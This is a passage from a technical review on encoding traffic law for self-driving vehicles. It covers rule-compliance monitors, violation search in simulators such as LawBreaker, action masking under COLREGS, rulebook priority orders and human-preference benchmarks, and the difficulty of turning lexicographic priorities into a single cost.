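The emergency-lane rule, R_I4, has a 100% score because it applies only in congestion or slow-moving traffic, and Maierhofer and colleagues note that this situation did not occur in the recordings. The left side of the implication was always false, so every vehicle satisfied the rule vacuously, whatever it did. The score therefore does not show that German drivers make room for ambulances.

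The U-turn rule has no such condition, so its perfect score means that every vehicle did avoid turning round. But almost nobody would attempt a U-turn in a few seconds of moving motorway traffic, so the score is little evidence of how drivers behave, and it does not show that the monitor would detect a U-turn. The perfect scores do show that these rules raise no false alarms in ordinary driving.

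A monitor can make this visible by also counting how often each rule's condition was met. The count would distinguish a rule that was kept in 400 traffic jams from one that was never tested because no traffic jam occurred. Another remedy is to build the missing situation. Maierhofer and colleagues left the rule on entering vehicles, R_I5, out of the highD run because the recordings had no access ramps. They tested it in a separate scenario with a ramp, where one vehicle broke the rule and two kept it.

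In congested traffic, a monitor can have the opposite problem and report breaches that drivers cannot avoid. Yu and colleagues tested their 2022 monitor on crowded Chinese motorways and found many breaches of the minimum speed. One car was doing 58 km/h in the innermost lane, where the minimum was 110. A driver in a jam cannot obey that rule, but the formula made no exception. The German rule on impeding traffic does make an exception when a slow vehicle is ahead. Yu and colleagues propose adding a module that cancels reported breaches when the surrounding traffic leaves the driver no choice.

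### Searching for breaches in driving software

Recorded traffic mostly contains ordinary situations, so a test of driving software has to look for difficult ones. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) built a program that searches a simulator for situations in which the software breaks the law. They wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic (STL) and tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

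The program first works out the different ways to break each formula. A formula of the form "whenever a or b holds, c must hold" can be broken in two ways, by a without c or by b without c. For a yellow light, the car might hesitate after reaching the stop line, or drive on when it had room to stop. The program found 82 such ways across all the laws tested.

It then searches for a scenario that produces each breach. It first runs 20 random scenarios and uses robustness to measure how close each came to the breach. It then combines and alters the most promising ones, for instance by changing the weather or another car's speed, and repeats this for 20 generations.

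Apollo broke 14 of the laws, counting sub-rules separately, and 173 of the generated scenarios also ended in accidents. In one type of case, the car reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. It also drove fast in heavy rain or fog. The newer version, Apollo 6.0, caused 96 of the accidents, and the older one caused 77. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo 6.0's deep-learning model, which drives more aggressively.

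Averaged over three scenarios and both versions, the search covered about 23 of the 82 ways to break a rule per run, only somewhat more than the 20 covered by the same number of random scenarios.

Some of the breaches also come from how the formulas translate the law. Chinese law allows vehicles to pass on a green light, but the formula requires the car to start moving within two time steps if nothing with priority is in the way. The formula for right turns on red also changes "can pass" to "must pass". Waiting too long at a green light is annoying and inefficient, but the law only permits the car to go, so counting the wait as a breach overstates how often Apollo broke the law.

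LawBreaker shows that a breach can happen but doesn't estimate how often. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) estimates that probability for a simulated lane-change system, using four of the German motorway rules as monitors. Splitting methods run many simulations, keep those that come closest to a breach, and start new runs from them. If a tenth of the runs survive each of four rounds, the estimated probability of a breach is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This avoids waiting for such a rare event to happen by chance. In four-second simulations, the method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives while using fewer runs.

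More recent tests have used real vehicles. Jian and colleagues put a monitor on board 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese national competition. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them. More than half of the systems failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on a crosswalk, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's reports.

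The organisers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe everyday driving. They show that breaches are easy to provoke in current systems from leading research institutions. The monitor checked requirements from the organisers' language-model system, not temporal-logic formulas.

### A monitor that regulators could use

Yu, Zhao and colleagues designed a monitor that could supply evidence to a government (*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, *Nature Communications*, 2024). Their 2022 version used the vehicle's own decisions, but the published version is fact-based, so its verdicts do not depend on the intentions the driving software reports.

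An online monitor has to determine which traffic laws apply at each moment. Yu and colleagues gave each article of the law a trigger, a set of conditions that must hold before the monitor checks whether the vehicle complies. The monitor's modules are nested, so the one for overtaking includes the one for changing lanes, which includes the one for driving on a lane line. Each check therefore runs only once, and an engineer can update one article without rewriting the others.

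Where the law gives no number, they looked for one in recorded driving, on the principles that there should be no crashes and that the ego vehicle should not force others to brake or steer noticeably. The 2022 version, for example, sets the minimum gap to the car behind at 14 metres, because most drivers in the recordings slowed only gently when another car moved in 14 to 20 metres ahead of them.

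They applied the same approach to the ban on driving on a lane line, which needs a time limit because every lane change involves crossing a line. The 2022 version allowed six seconds. In the larger data set used for the published study, 99.04% of lane changes took six seconds or less.

Thresholds taken from common behaviour are easier to defend in a dispute, since few drivers would accept a fine for doing what nearly everyone does. But they are circular as a measure of compliance, because most drivers will comply by design, even where common behaviour is dangerous. If Maierhofer and colleagues had chosen their safe distance this way, tailgating might have disappeared from their results.

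Yu and colleagues accept more missed breaches in return for fewer false accusations. Gressenbuch and Althoff instead give more weight to finding every breach, because a vehicle that fails to foresee another driver's violation may crash. A monitor tuned for one purpose may therefore work poorly for the other.

The 2024 study used two data sets with more than 84,000 trajectories from four Chinese motorways and four city junctions. Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor on a self-driving commercial vehicle made by the Chinese company FAW Jiefang and staged three typical motorway violations. The monitor gave stable and accurate results, with a computing time of about 1.3 milliseconds. Such a monitor is therefore fast enough to run on the road, though three staged violations are a small test of its accuracy.

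### From warning to correction

A monitor that checks only what has already happened can report a breach but cannot prevent it. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and the limit drops to 80 km/h at a sign ahead. Slowing to the new limit at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 154 metres. If the monitor reacts only when the car passes the sign, the car will be speeding for another 5.6 seconds. To prevent the breach, a program has to check the planned trajectory and intervene at least 154 metres before the sign.

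The program could also wait until the car is 31 metres away and brake at 10 m/s², but braking that hard with no vehicle ahead breaks the braking rule, R_G2. Between 154 and 31 metres, the program can keep to the speed limit only by breaking R_G2, so the last moment to intervene depends on which other rules the vehicle must follow.

Runtime enforcement means checking each command or planned trajectory before the vehicle carries it out, and replacing it if it would break a rule. The crudest enforcers switch to an emergency controller. Mehdipour and colleagues describe vehicle-following systems that can use any usual controller, because a verified emergency controller takes over whenever an action would be unsafe. This works for preventing collisions, but an emergency stop is a poor response to a missed turn signal.

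A gentler method is to repair the trajectory by keeping the part that complies and changing only what follows. If the rules are in STL, the program can use robustness to find where the margin is lowest and check whether a small change improves it. In the speed-limit example, the program could keep the car's path and replace only its speeds from the point where braking must begin.

Repair is harder when there are several ways to satisfy a formula. A car about to break the safe-distance rule could slow down or leave the lane, since the rule covers only vehicles in the same lane. The 2024 work on trajectory repair mentioned in the previous section handles this by combining a satisfiability solver, which searches for a combination of true and false predicates that satisfies the formula, with reachability analysis, which computes the positions and speeds the vehicle can still reach. If the next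 lane is occupied, the car can't leave its lane, so the repair has to slow it down.

### Removing unlawful actions at sea

With a learned policy, a program can intervene even earlier, before the policy chooses an action. Action masking removes every action that would break a rule, and the policy picks from the rest. The most complete example concerns ships on the open sea.

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). When two powered vessels meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other should normally keep its course and speed. A manoeuvre required in one encounter can therefore breach the rules in another, so the monitor must identify the type of encounter before judging an action.

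Researchers formalized these rules in temporal logic and built them into a reinforcement-learning agent that steers a simulated vessel. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. It computes all the positions that other vessels could reach, instead of a single forecast, and evaluates the predicates on these sets.
2. A statechart, which is a diagram of situations and the transitions between them, represents the rules and their priorities and determines which duty applies.
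3. The program verifies which of the agent's actions comply with that duty.
4. The agent chooses among the verified actions.

In simulated encounters with a high risk of collision, the masked agent always complied with the formalized rules, never collided, and usually reached its destination, both during and after training. An unmasked agent has to break rules and crash during training to learn to avoid doing so.

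Two agents without the mask did much worse. One had no knowledge of the rules and the other received information about them, but both still broke rules and collided frequently after training. The comparison does not prove that a better-trained agent would also fail, but it shows that a mask is attractive because compliance does not depend on how well the agent has learned. With the mask, even a policy that chose actions at random would comply, though it might never reach its destination.

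Masking during training also lets the agent learn which options it has and plan around the rules. If a filter is instead added to a finished policy that was trained without the rules, the policy may keep selecting actions that the filter rejects.

Similar methods exist for cars. Mehdipour and colleagues list systems that use safe distances or reachability analysis to restrict a learned policy's actions, for example during lane changes. But a car has less room than a ship on the open sea, more traffic around it, and less time to react.

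### What the guarantee assumes

Perfect compliance in these experiments means compliance with the formulas, given the data the program received. If the formula requires a car to move on green, the enforcer will make it move. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the predicate for yielding is false and the mask leaves every action available. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Apollo the true positions of other road users, because its perception software was still under development. Their results therefore don't cover breaches that start with a sensor error.

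The guarantee also holds only if the set of positions considered possible for other road users includes where they actually go. If the program assumes that others obey the law, a driver who runs a red light falls outside the set. Allowing for every physically possible movement solves this, but in dense traffic the sets soon cover most of the road and leave the vehicle almost nowhere to go. Manas and colleagues describe a compromise in which the planner assumes that others comply but also tries to predict when they will not.

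The vehicle must also respond as the program's model predicts. On ice, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² in the model may manage only 1 m/s², which increases the distance it needs to slow to the new speed limit from 154 metres to 309. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a two-level design that addresses part of this problem, in which a planner uses a simple model and a monitor computes corrections with a more detailed one.

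Finally, a mask must always leave at least one lawful action. An action that complies now can lead to a situation where every option breaks a rule, so the mask has to check far enough ahead to avoid such situations, or fall back on an emergency manoeuvre. The vehicle can also get stuck while obeying the rules. If the mask forbids crossing the solid line, the vehicle will wait behind the broken-down car for as long as the breakdown lasts, because a mask cannot trade off two seconds across the line against an hour's wait.

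## Ranking rules that conflict: rulebooks

A car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle may have to either cross a solid line for two seconds or wait for an hour. To choose, its planner needs a priority between the two rules. Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a priority relation among them. Each rule assigns a violation score to every possible outcome, where an outcome includes the movements of the ego vehicle and all other road users. The rules can come from traffic law, ethics, local custom, or a preference for a short and comfortable trip.

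Unlike an action mask, a rulebook doesn't forbid any action outright. Censi and colleagues reason that sometimes every available option is terrible, and the vehicle still has to choose the least bad one.

### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

The priority relation is a preorder. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A preorder allows two rules to be related in three ways. The examples are from Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*:

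- One rule outranks the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly.
- The rules have equal rank, as with staying in the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
- The rules are unranked, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

The priorities among rules then determine an order among trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule that outranks it. In symbols, whenever r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ that outranks r must have r′(x) < r′(y). Trajectory x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

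In Halder and colleagues' example of the broken-down car, trajectory b passes the car and returns to its lane, while trajectory e stays in its lane. If progress outranks lane keeping, b is strictly better, because its better progress makes up for its lane violation and nothing makes up for e's poor progress. If the two rules are unranked relative to each other, neither trajectory is at least as good as the other, so the rulebook doesn't rank them either.

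Censi and colleagues prove that this order never runs in a circle. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule r. The proof has to find a higher rule that makes up for this:

1. Consider r and all the rules above it, and keep only those on which x, y and z do not all have the same score. Pick one that none of the others outranks.
2. On this rule, x cannot do worse than y. A higher rule would have to make up for it, but the three trajectories tie on every higher rule. For the same reason, y cannot do worse than z.
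3. The three scores are not all equal, so x does better than z on this rule.
4. The rule must lie above r, because the same argument applied to r would show that x does no worse than z there.

If every rule has its own rank, the rules form a lexicographic order, which compares trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), a conventional weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank.

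### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate unranked rules with a vehicle that has an obstacle in its lane. The vehicle can (a) stop behind the obstacle, (b) squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a proper distance, by (c) a shorter route or (d) a longer one. Four rules apply, and the first three have scores of only 0 or 1 to keep the example simple.

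| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past in its lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between them. This order ranks four of the six pairs of trajectories. Trajectories b, c and d are better than a because they avoid the blockage, which outranks every other rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and their other scores are the same.

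The other two pairs, b with c and b with d, stay unranked. Compared with c, b does worse on clearance, and the two tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above clearance. The shorter length of b can't make up for this, since path length ranks below clearance. Compared with b, c does worse on lane keeping and no better on any rule ranked above it.

Adding one more priority, between lane keeping and clearance, settles the order of both pairs. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the vehicle squeezes past. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the vehicle crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, scoring clearance by how far the gap fell short of the threshold. The planned paths differed as expected.

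Censi and colleagues consider the unranked pairs an advantage because the rulebook's writer can leave undecided whatever they don't care about. Under the first rulebook, a and d cannot be the best choices, even though it doesn't specify how much room a stationary car needs.

### Refining a rulebook without reversing it

A planner eventually needs a complete order. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for reaching one, and prove that if x was strictly better than y before any of these operations, it remains so afterward.

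- **Add a priority between two rules.** Every rule on which x does worse already has a higher rule that makes up for it. The new priority leaves the old ones in place, so that higher rule still does.
- **Merge rules of equal rank.** The merged score might be a weighted sum with positive weights. If x does worse on the sum, it must do worse on at least one of the original rules, and a rule above all of them already made up for that.
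- **Append a rule at the very bottom.** Since x was strictly better, it does better on at least one of the old rules. That rule outranks the new one, so it makes up for any loss there. The new rule can only break exact ties.

When two rules of equal rank disagree about which of two paths is better, they can't settle the choice any more than two unranked rules can, because doing better on one doesn't make up for doing worse on the other. Once the rules are merged into a single score, their weights decide. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car had to change lanes before a turn while a stationary vehicle was in the way. The merged score was the amount by which the lane change fell short of the proper distance from the junction, plus a constant times how sharply the car turned. Changing the constant changed the planned path, although the priorities stayed the same.

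Putting a new rule anywhere except at the bottom can reverse preferences. If someone added path length to the example last and ranked it at the top, the best trajectory would be a, which never gets past the obstacle. Even an unranked new rule can undo a preference, because a trajectory that was strictly better may do worse on the new rule, with no higher-ranked rule to offset the difference.

This limits one use that Censi and colleagues suggest, which is to write a base rulebook of rules that are valid everywhere and extend it for each country. A local traffic law normally belongs above passenger comfort, so if the base rulebook already includes comfort, the guarantee doesn't cover adding the law. The approach works if the base contains only the most important rules, each country adds its laws below them, and manufacturers add comfort and path length last.

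### Rules in equivalence classes

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, require every rule to be ranked. They sort the rules into equivalence classes, groups of rules with equal priority, and put the classes in a strict order. To compare two trajectories, they find each one's largest violation score in the highest class that either violates. The trajectory with the lower score is better. If the scores tie, the comparison moves to the next class.

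In one example, the top class is clearance from parked vehicles, the middle class contains lane keeping and the speed limit, and the bottom class is comfort. Trajectory a ranks worst of the three because it passes too close to a parked vehicle. Trajectories b and c keep enough distance but violate rules in the middle class. The largest violation score in that class is 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so b ranks best.

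This method ranks almost every pair, but it needs a common scale. Xiao and colleagues give every rule a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to decide what distance across a lane boundary is as bad as driving 10 km/h too fast.

Taking the maximum also ignores smaller violations in the same class. Suppose two trajectories both score 0.4 on the speed limit, but one scores 0.3 on lane keeping and the other 0.1. The maximum is 0.4 for both, so the trajectory with worse lane keeping could win on comfort. Under Censi and colleagues' original definition, the one with better lane keeping would win. Exact ties like this are rare when scores are continuous.

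Xiao and colleagues also use their ranking of rules to grade drives. A trajectory fails if their program can find a better one that the vehicle could have driven from the same starting point. A vehicle can therefore pass if it had to break a rule. However, an almost perfect drive fails if the program finds a slightly better one, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

### Collisions with and without fault

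Censi and colleagues' most contentious example is an unavoidable collision. They gave their planner data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The one in the ego vehicle's lane was driving on the wrong side of the road. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². If it braked in its own lane, it would hit the vehicle there at about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h). Swerving into the opposite lane would give it more distance to brake, so it would hit the other vehicle more slowly.

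Censi and colleagues first used a single rule that scored every collision by its speed, and the planner swerved. They then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above avoiding collisions that a third party causes. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane, even though the impact was faster.

The second rulebook ranks avoiding blame above reducing harm. One reason to want this is that swerving makes the driver in the opposite lane suffer for someone else's mistake. Another is that other road users can more easily predict a vehicle that stays in its lane.

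But under a strict priority, even a slight violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Under this rulebook, a head-on crash at 50 km/h with a wrong-way driver is better than a scrape at 4 km/h that is the ego vehicle's fault. The order also protects the manufacturer from liability, while the passengers and the people in the other car are injured. A rulebook could avoid this by ranking serious harm to people first and fault second.

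The software also has to decide who is at fault before the collision, while a court decides afterwards and may disagree. The Dutch Supreme Court excused the driver who swerved into another car to avoid a deer. A fault rule that treats every such swerve as the ego vehicle's fault would have ranked that choice last.

### When the outcome is uncertain

A rulebook compares outcomes, but a planner has to choose a trajectory while other road users' behaviour is still uncertain, and that behaviour may depend on the choice. Wongpiromsarn notes that a pedestrian is more likely to step out if a car slows down near a crosswalk. The same trajectory can therefore have many possible violation scores, each with its own probability.

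Wongpiromsarn uses a risk measure to reduce these to one number per rule, subtracts a threshold, and sets negative results to zero. The new scores form a rulebook on trajectories, so the order still can't contain cycles.

The threshold lets lower rules affect the ranking under strict priorities. No trajectory in traffic has a collision risk of exactly zero, and two trajectories almost never have exactly the same risk. Without a threshold, a collision rule at the top would therefore determine nearly every comparison. For example, a threshold of 0.02 sets expected collision scores of 0.010 and 0.011 both to zero, so lower rules determine which trajectory ranks higher.

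The choice of risk measure can also change whether a trajectory satisfies a rule. Suppose a trajectory has a collision score of 0 in 95% of cases, 10 in 4% and 100 in 1%. Its expected score is 1.4 and its worst case is 100. Its value at risk at the 90% level, which is the lowest score that it stays at or below with at least 90% probability, is 0. Its conditional value at risk, which here is the average of the worst 10% of cases, is 14. With a threshold of 5, the trajectory satisfies the rule under the expected score and value at risk, but violates it under the worst case and conditional value at risk.

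### Testing a rulebook against people

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook ranks driving as people do. They worked mainly at the self-driving company Motional, where experts wrote a 14-rule rulebook without seeing the test data. Its top priority was avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, then staying in the drivable area. The speed limit and lane keeping were near the bottom.

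For the test, Helou and colleagues simulated 576 trajectories through 92 traffic scenarios, several for each scenario. They then showed pairs of videos to 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and asked which of the two drives was more reasonable. The participants gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers combined the answers into one verdict for each pair.

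The scenarios forced trade-offs between rules. The average trajectory broke four rules, and only about 4% of trajectories broke none. The setting was otherwise simple, with two maps, sunny weather, and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users did not react to the ego vehicle, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

The rulebook did not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one trajectory came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. Its rankings matched the crowd's on 78.9% of the remaining pairs. Adding a small decision tree to rank the other 118 gave a match of 78.4% over the whole set. The median participant's answers matched the crowd's 84.1% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the participants because their own answers counted towards the crowd's.

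Much of the disagreement came from pairs that also divided people. Where at most 60% of participants chose the same video, the rulebook and tree matched the verdict on 57.4% of pairs, little better than chance. But they also got about 13% of pairs wrong where more than 90% of participants agreed. A random forest, a trained model that combines many decision trees, got only about 7% of those pairs wrong using the same 14 violation scores. So the scores contained information that the rulebook's fixed order did not use.

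In one pair of videos, for example, the first showed the ego vehicle passing far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second showed it straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favoured the first drive because it ranks staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clearance, but all 14 participants preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data, much as Wongpiromsarn's thresholds do for risk.

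Other mistakes came from individual rules rather than their ranking. The required distance from pedestrians on the pavement was so large that the rulebook favoured a lane change that all 14 participants found unnecessary. The required distance from pedestrians on the road did not increase enough with speed, so a fast pass scored better than a slower, closer one that 33 of 34 participants preferred. The rulebook also had no rule about giving way at crosswalks.

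The trained models had a more serious fault. In one scenario, the ego vehicle would hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 participants considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The random forest and a logistic regression model, which adds up the weighted scores, both chose hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook can't make this mistake, because its top rule determines the choice. For a vehicle on the road, avoiding this mistake matters more than the few percentage points of agreement gained by using a random forest.

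### ScenicRules

In February 2026, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for driving software with a larger rulebook of 19 formalized objectives, each with a violation score. Most also have a signal temporal logic (STL) formula, while others, such as staying close to the middle of the lane, are only quantities to minimize.

Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, so Chang and colleagues rank groups of rules instead. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, social interpretability (behaving in ways others can predict) and precautionary measures. The two lowest groups are progress and passenger comfort. Users can reorder the groups for special cases, such as ranking progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

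They checked this default order against the answers from *The Reasonable Crowd*, leaving out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Median participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| ScenicRules, with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| ScenicRules, default | 80.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |

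The methods' results vary by about two to three percentage points depending on how the data are split, so most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to mean much. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences among people. This is plausible, but the older rulebook's errors on pairs where people almost all agreed suggest that there are other causes too.

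Chang and colleagues then used a program to find the best order of groups for each scenario separately, keeping the safety-critical group on top. Agreement rose to 85.97%, or 85.08% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context. The size of the gain is less certain, because four movable groups can be ordered in 24 ways and each scenario has only about 18 pairs, so the best order will fit some of the noise. They do not report testing the new orders on separate data.

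One of the reordered scenarios supports their conclusion better than the average does. In this scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle. The default order favours an evasive lane change, because clearance outranks predictability, but most participants wanted the vehicle to keep its course. The pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions.

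Rule definitions mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the vehicle's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 81% to 79%. Adding up clearance violations over time instead of taking the worst moment changed only six preferences.

The benchmark can also be used to find failures in driving software. It includes 200 common traffic situations and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, and a search program varies details such as speeds and distances to provoke violations. Chang and colleagues tested two agents in a simulator: a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many runs broke at least one rule and the average error, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to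 higher-priority rules.

| Situations | Runs with a violation: planner | Runs with a violation: learned policy | Average error: planner | Average error: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

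The share of runs with a violation is less informative than the average error, because even a slightly short gap counts as a violation and the search was designed to find violations. In near-accidents between vehicles, both agents broke a rule almost every time, but the planner's average error was nearly twice the learned policy's. In common situations, the learned policy was slightly worse.

The same situation could also produce different failures. When an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle in one run failed to yield and hit it. In another run it swerved, avoided the collision, and ended up outside the drivable area. Each run broke three rules, so a count of broken rules would not separate them, but any rulebook with collisions at the top ranks the swerve as better. Both agents are simple, so the results show that the benchmark can find such failures,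 but not how often commercial vehicles have them.

### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would let manufacturers decide the rest. At the time, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rules as minor as "do not scare farm animals". They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be beyond discussion.

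Regulators who want to rank traffic rules can copy little from existing law. Rule H1 of the British Highway Code, which Dagda and colleagues encode, ranks road users by the harm they can do but does not rank rules. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four priority levels by how legally binding they are. This works for deciding what a manufacturer must change to sell a car abroad, but less well on the road, because binding rules are not always the important ones. For example, British law requires vehicles to display number plates, while the two-second gap is only recommended, even though it does far more to prevent crashes.

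Asking experts would not automatically produce a ranking either. The reasons experts gave in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) include following traffic rules as a moral baseline, but also avoiding excessive caution that disrupts traffic.

In the meantime, developers choose the rankings. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks solid lane lines above dashed ones, citing common traffic laws, and puts speed rules last. With this ranking, the car in one scenario stops instead of changing lanes. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has 25 rules and gives yielding to cross traffic the same priority level as limits on jerky driving. Two of its rules measure only how closely the vehicle follows a recorded human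 drive, and its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate.

The priorities in a rulebook are at least written down, so they would be easier to challenge than priorities implicit in a car's behaviour. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which amounts to ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

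The third option is to learn the order from data. This becomes more attractive as rulebooks grow, because the number of pairs to compare rises from 91 with 14 rules to 19,900 with 200. But *The Reasonable Crowd* surveyed online workers with North American driving experience, who watched videos in which nobody could be hurt. Their answers are good evidence of what looks reasonable to other drivers, but weak evidence of how much risk a pedestrian should have to accept. The models that selected hitting a pedestrian were trained on those answers.

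It is sensible to fix the safety rules at the top of the ranking and use data only to rank the rules below them. Censi and colleagues propose this so that even manipulated data could not override the safety rules. Chang and colleagues followed the same principle when they reordered their groups.

A regulator who fixed only the order of the top rules would still leave much to the manufacturer. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could supply a rulebook for judging completed drives, and that designers could add a risk measure to each rule for planning. In the example with four possible risk scores, the choice of risk measure alone determines whether a trajectory with a 1% chance of a severe collision violates the top rule. A regulation that ranks collision avoidance first would therefore also have to specify the risk measure and the threshold.

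## Turning a priority order into a single cost

A lexicographic order determines which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. Most optimization software needs the size of the difference. Gradient-based solvers follow the slope of a cost, the sampling planner by Halder and colleagues gives more weight to trajectories with a lower cost, and reinforcement learning adds up rewards. These methods all work on a single number, so an engineer has to convert the priority order into one.

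### Why no exact number exists

An exact conversion is impossible in general, even with only two rules. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, cite a 1954 result by the economist Gerard Debreu: no function can assign a number to every pair of continuous scores so that the numbers reproduce the lexicographic order. The standard argument is short:

1. Suppose such a function exists and gives better pairs lower numbers. For every value x of the higher-priority score, the pair (x, 0) is better than (x, 1), so there is a gap between their two numbers.
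2. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because every pair with a lower x is better than every pair with a higher x.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every x would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, which is a contradiction.

A computer stores only finitely many values, so it could in principle number them all in order. But the resulting cost would jump from one value to the next, leaving a gradient-based solver without a usable gradient.

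The strict order is also too sensitive to small differences in practice. Halder and colleagues compare a trajectory with scores of (3.005, 100) to one with scores of (3.006, 2). The strict order ranks the first higher because its score on the higher-priority rule is 0.001 lower. If that score were a distance in metres, a difference of one millimetre would outweigh any difference on the other rule, although no car measures its position that precisely. A single cost that reproduced the order perfectly would be oversensitive too.

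### Weighted sums

The usual approach is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Chang and colleagues note that the driving benchmarks CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM all combine safety, progress and comfort this way. To rank Halder and colleagues' pair correctly, the higher-priority rule would need more than 98/0.001 = 98,000 times the weight of the other. If the scores on the higher-priority rule differed by only 0.0005, that minimum would double, so no fixed weight works for every pair.

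Weights that work in one scene can also fail in another. Suppose progress outranks lane keeping, waiting behind an obstacle costs 10 points of progress, and each second outside the lane costs one point. With equal weights, the vehicle will pass a broken-down car if that takes 5 seconds, but it will wait behind a row of stationary lorries that takes 40 seconds to pass. The priority order favours passing in both cases. Weighting progress five times as heavily makes the vehicle pass the lorries, but it will still wait behind a row that takes more than 50 seconds to pass. Halder and colleagues add that people easily misinterpret weights.

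A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose three trajectories score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, and the weights add up to 1. The middle trajectory always costs 6, and at least one of the others costs 5 or less, so no weights select the middle one. A rulebook can select it if the engineer treats any score up to 6 on the first rule as acceptable.

### One rule at a time

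Preemptive optimization avoids weights by solving a separate problem for each rule. The planner finds the lowest achievable cost on the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that reach it, and minimizes the next rule's cost among those. In the example of the broken-down car, minimizing the collision cost eliminates trajectory d, which hits something, and minimizing the progress cost then eliminates e, which waits. Minimizing the lane cost leaves b, which passes the car and returns to its lane.

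This is easy with five trajectories but slow with a continuous range of them, because each rule adds another optimization with more constraints than the last. It also keeps the strict order's oversensitivity.
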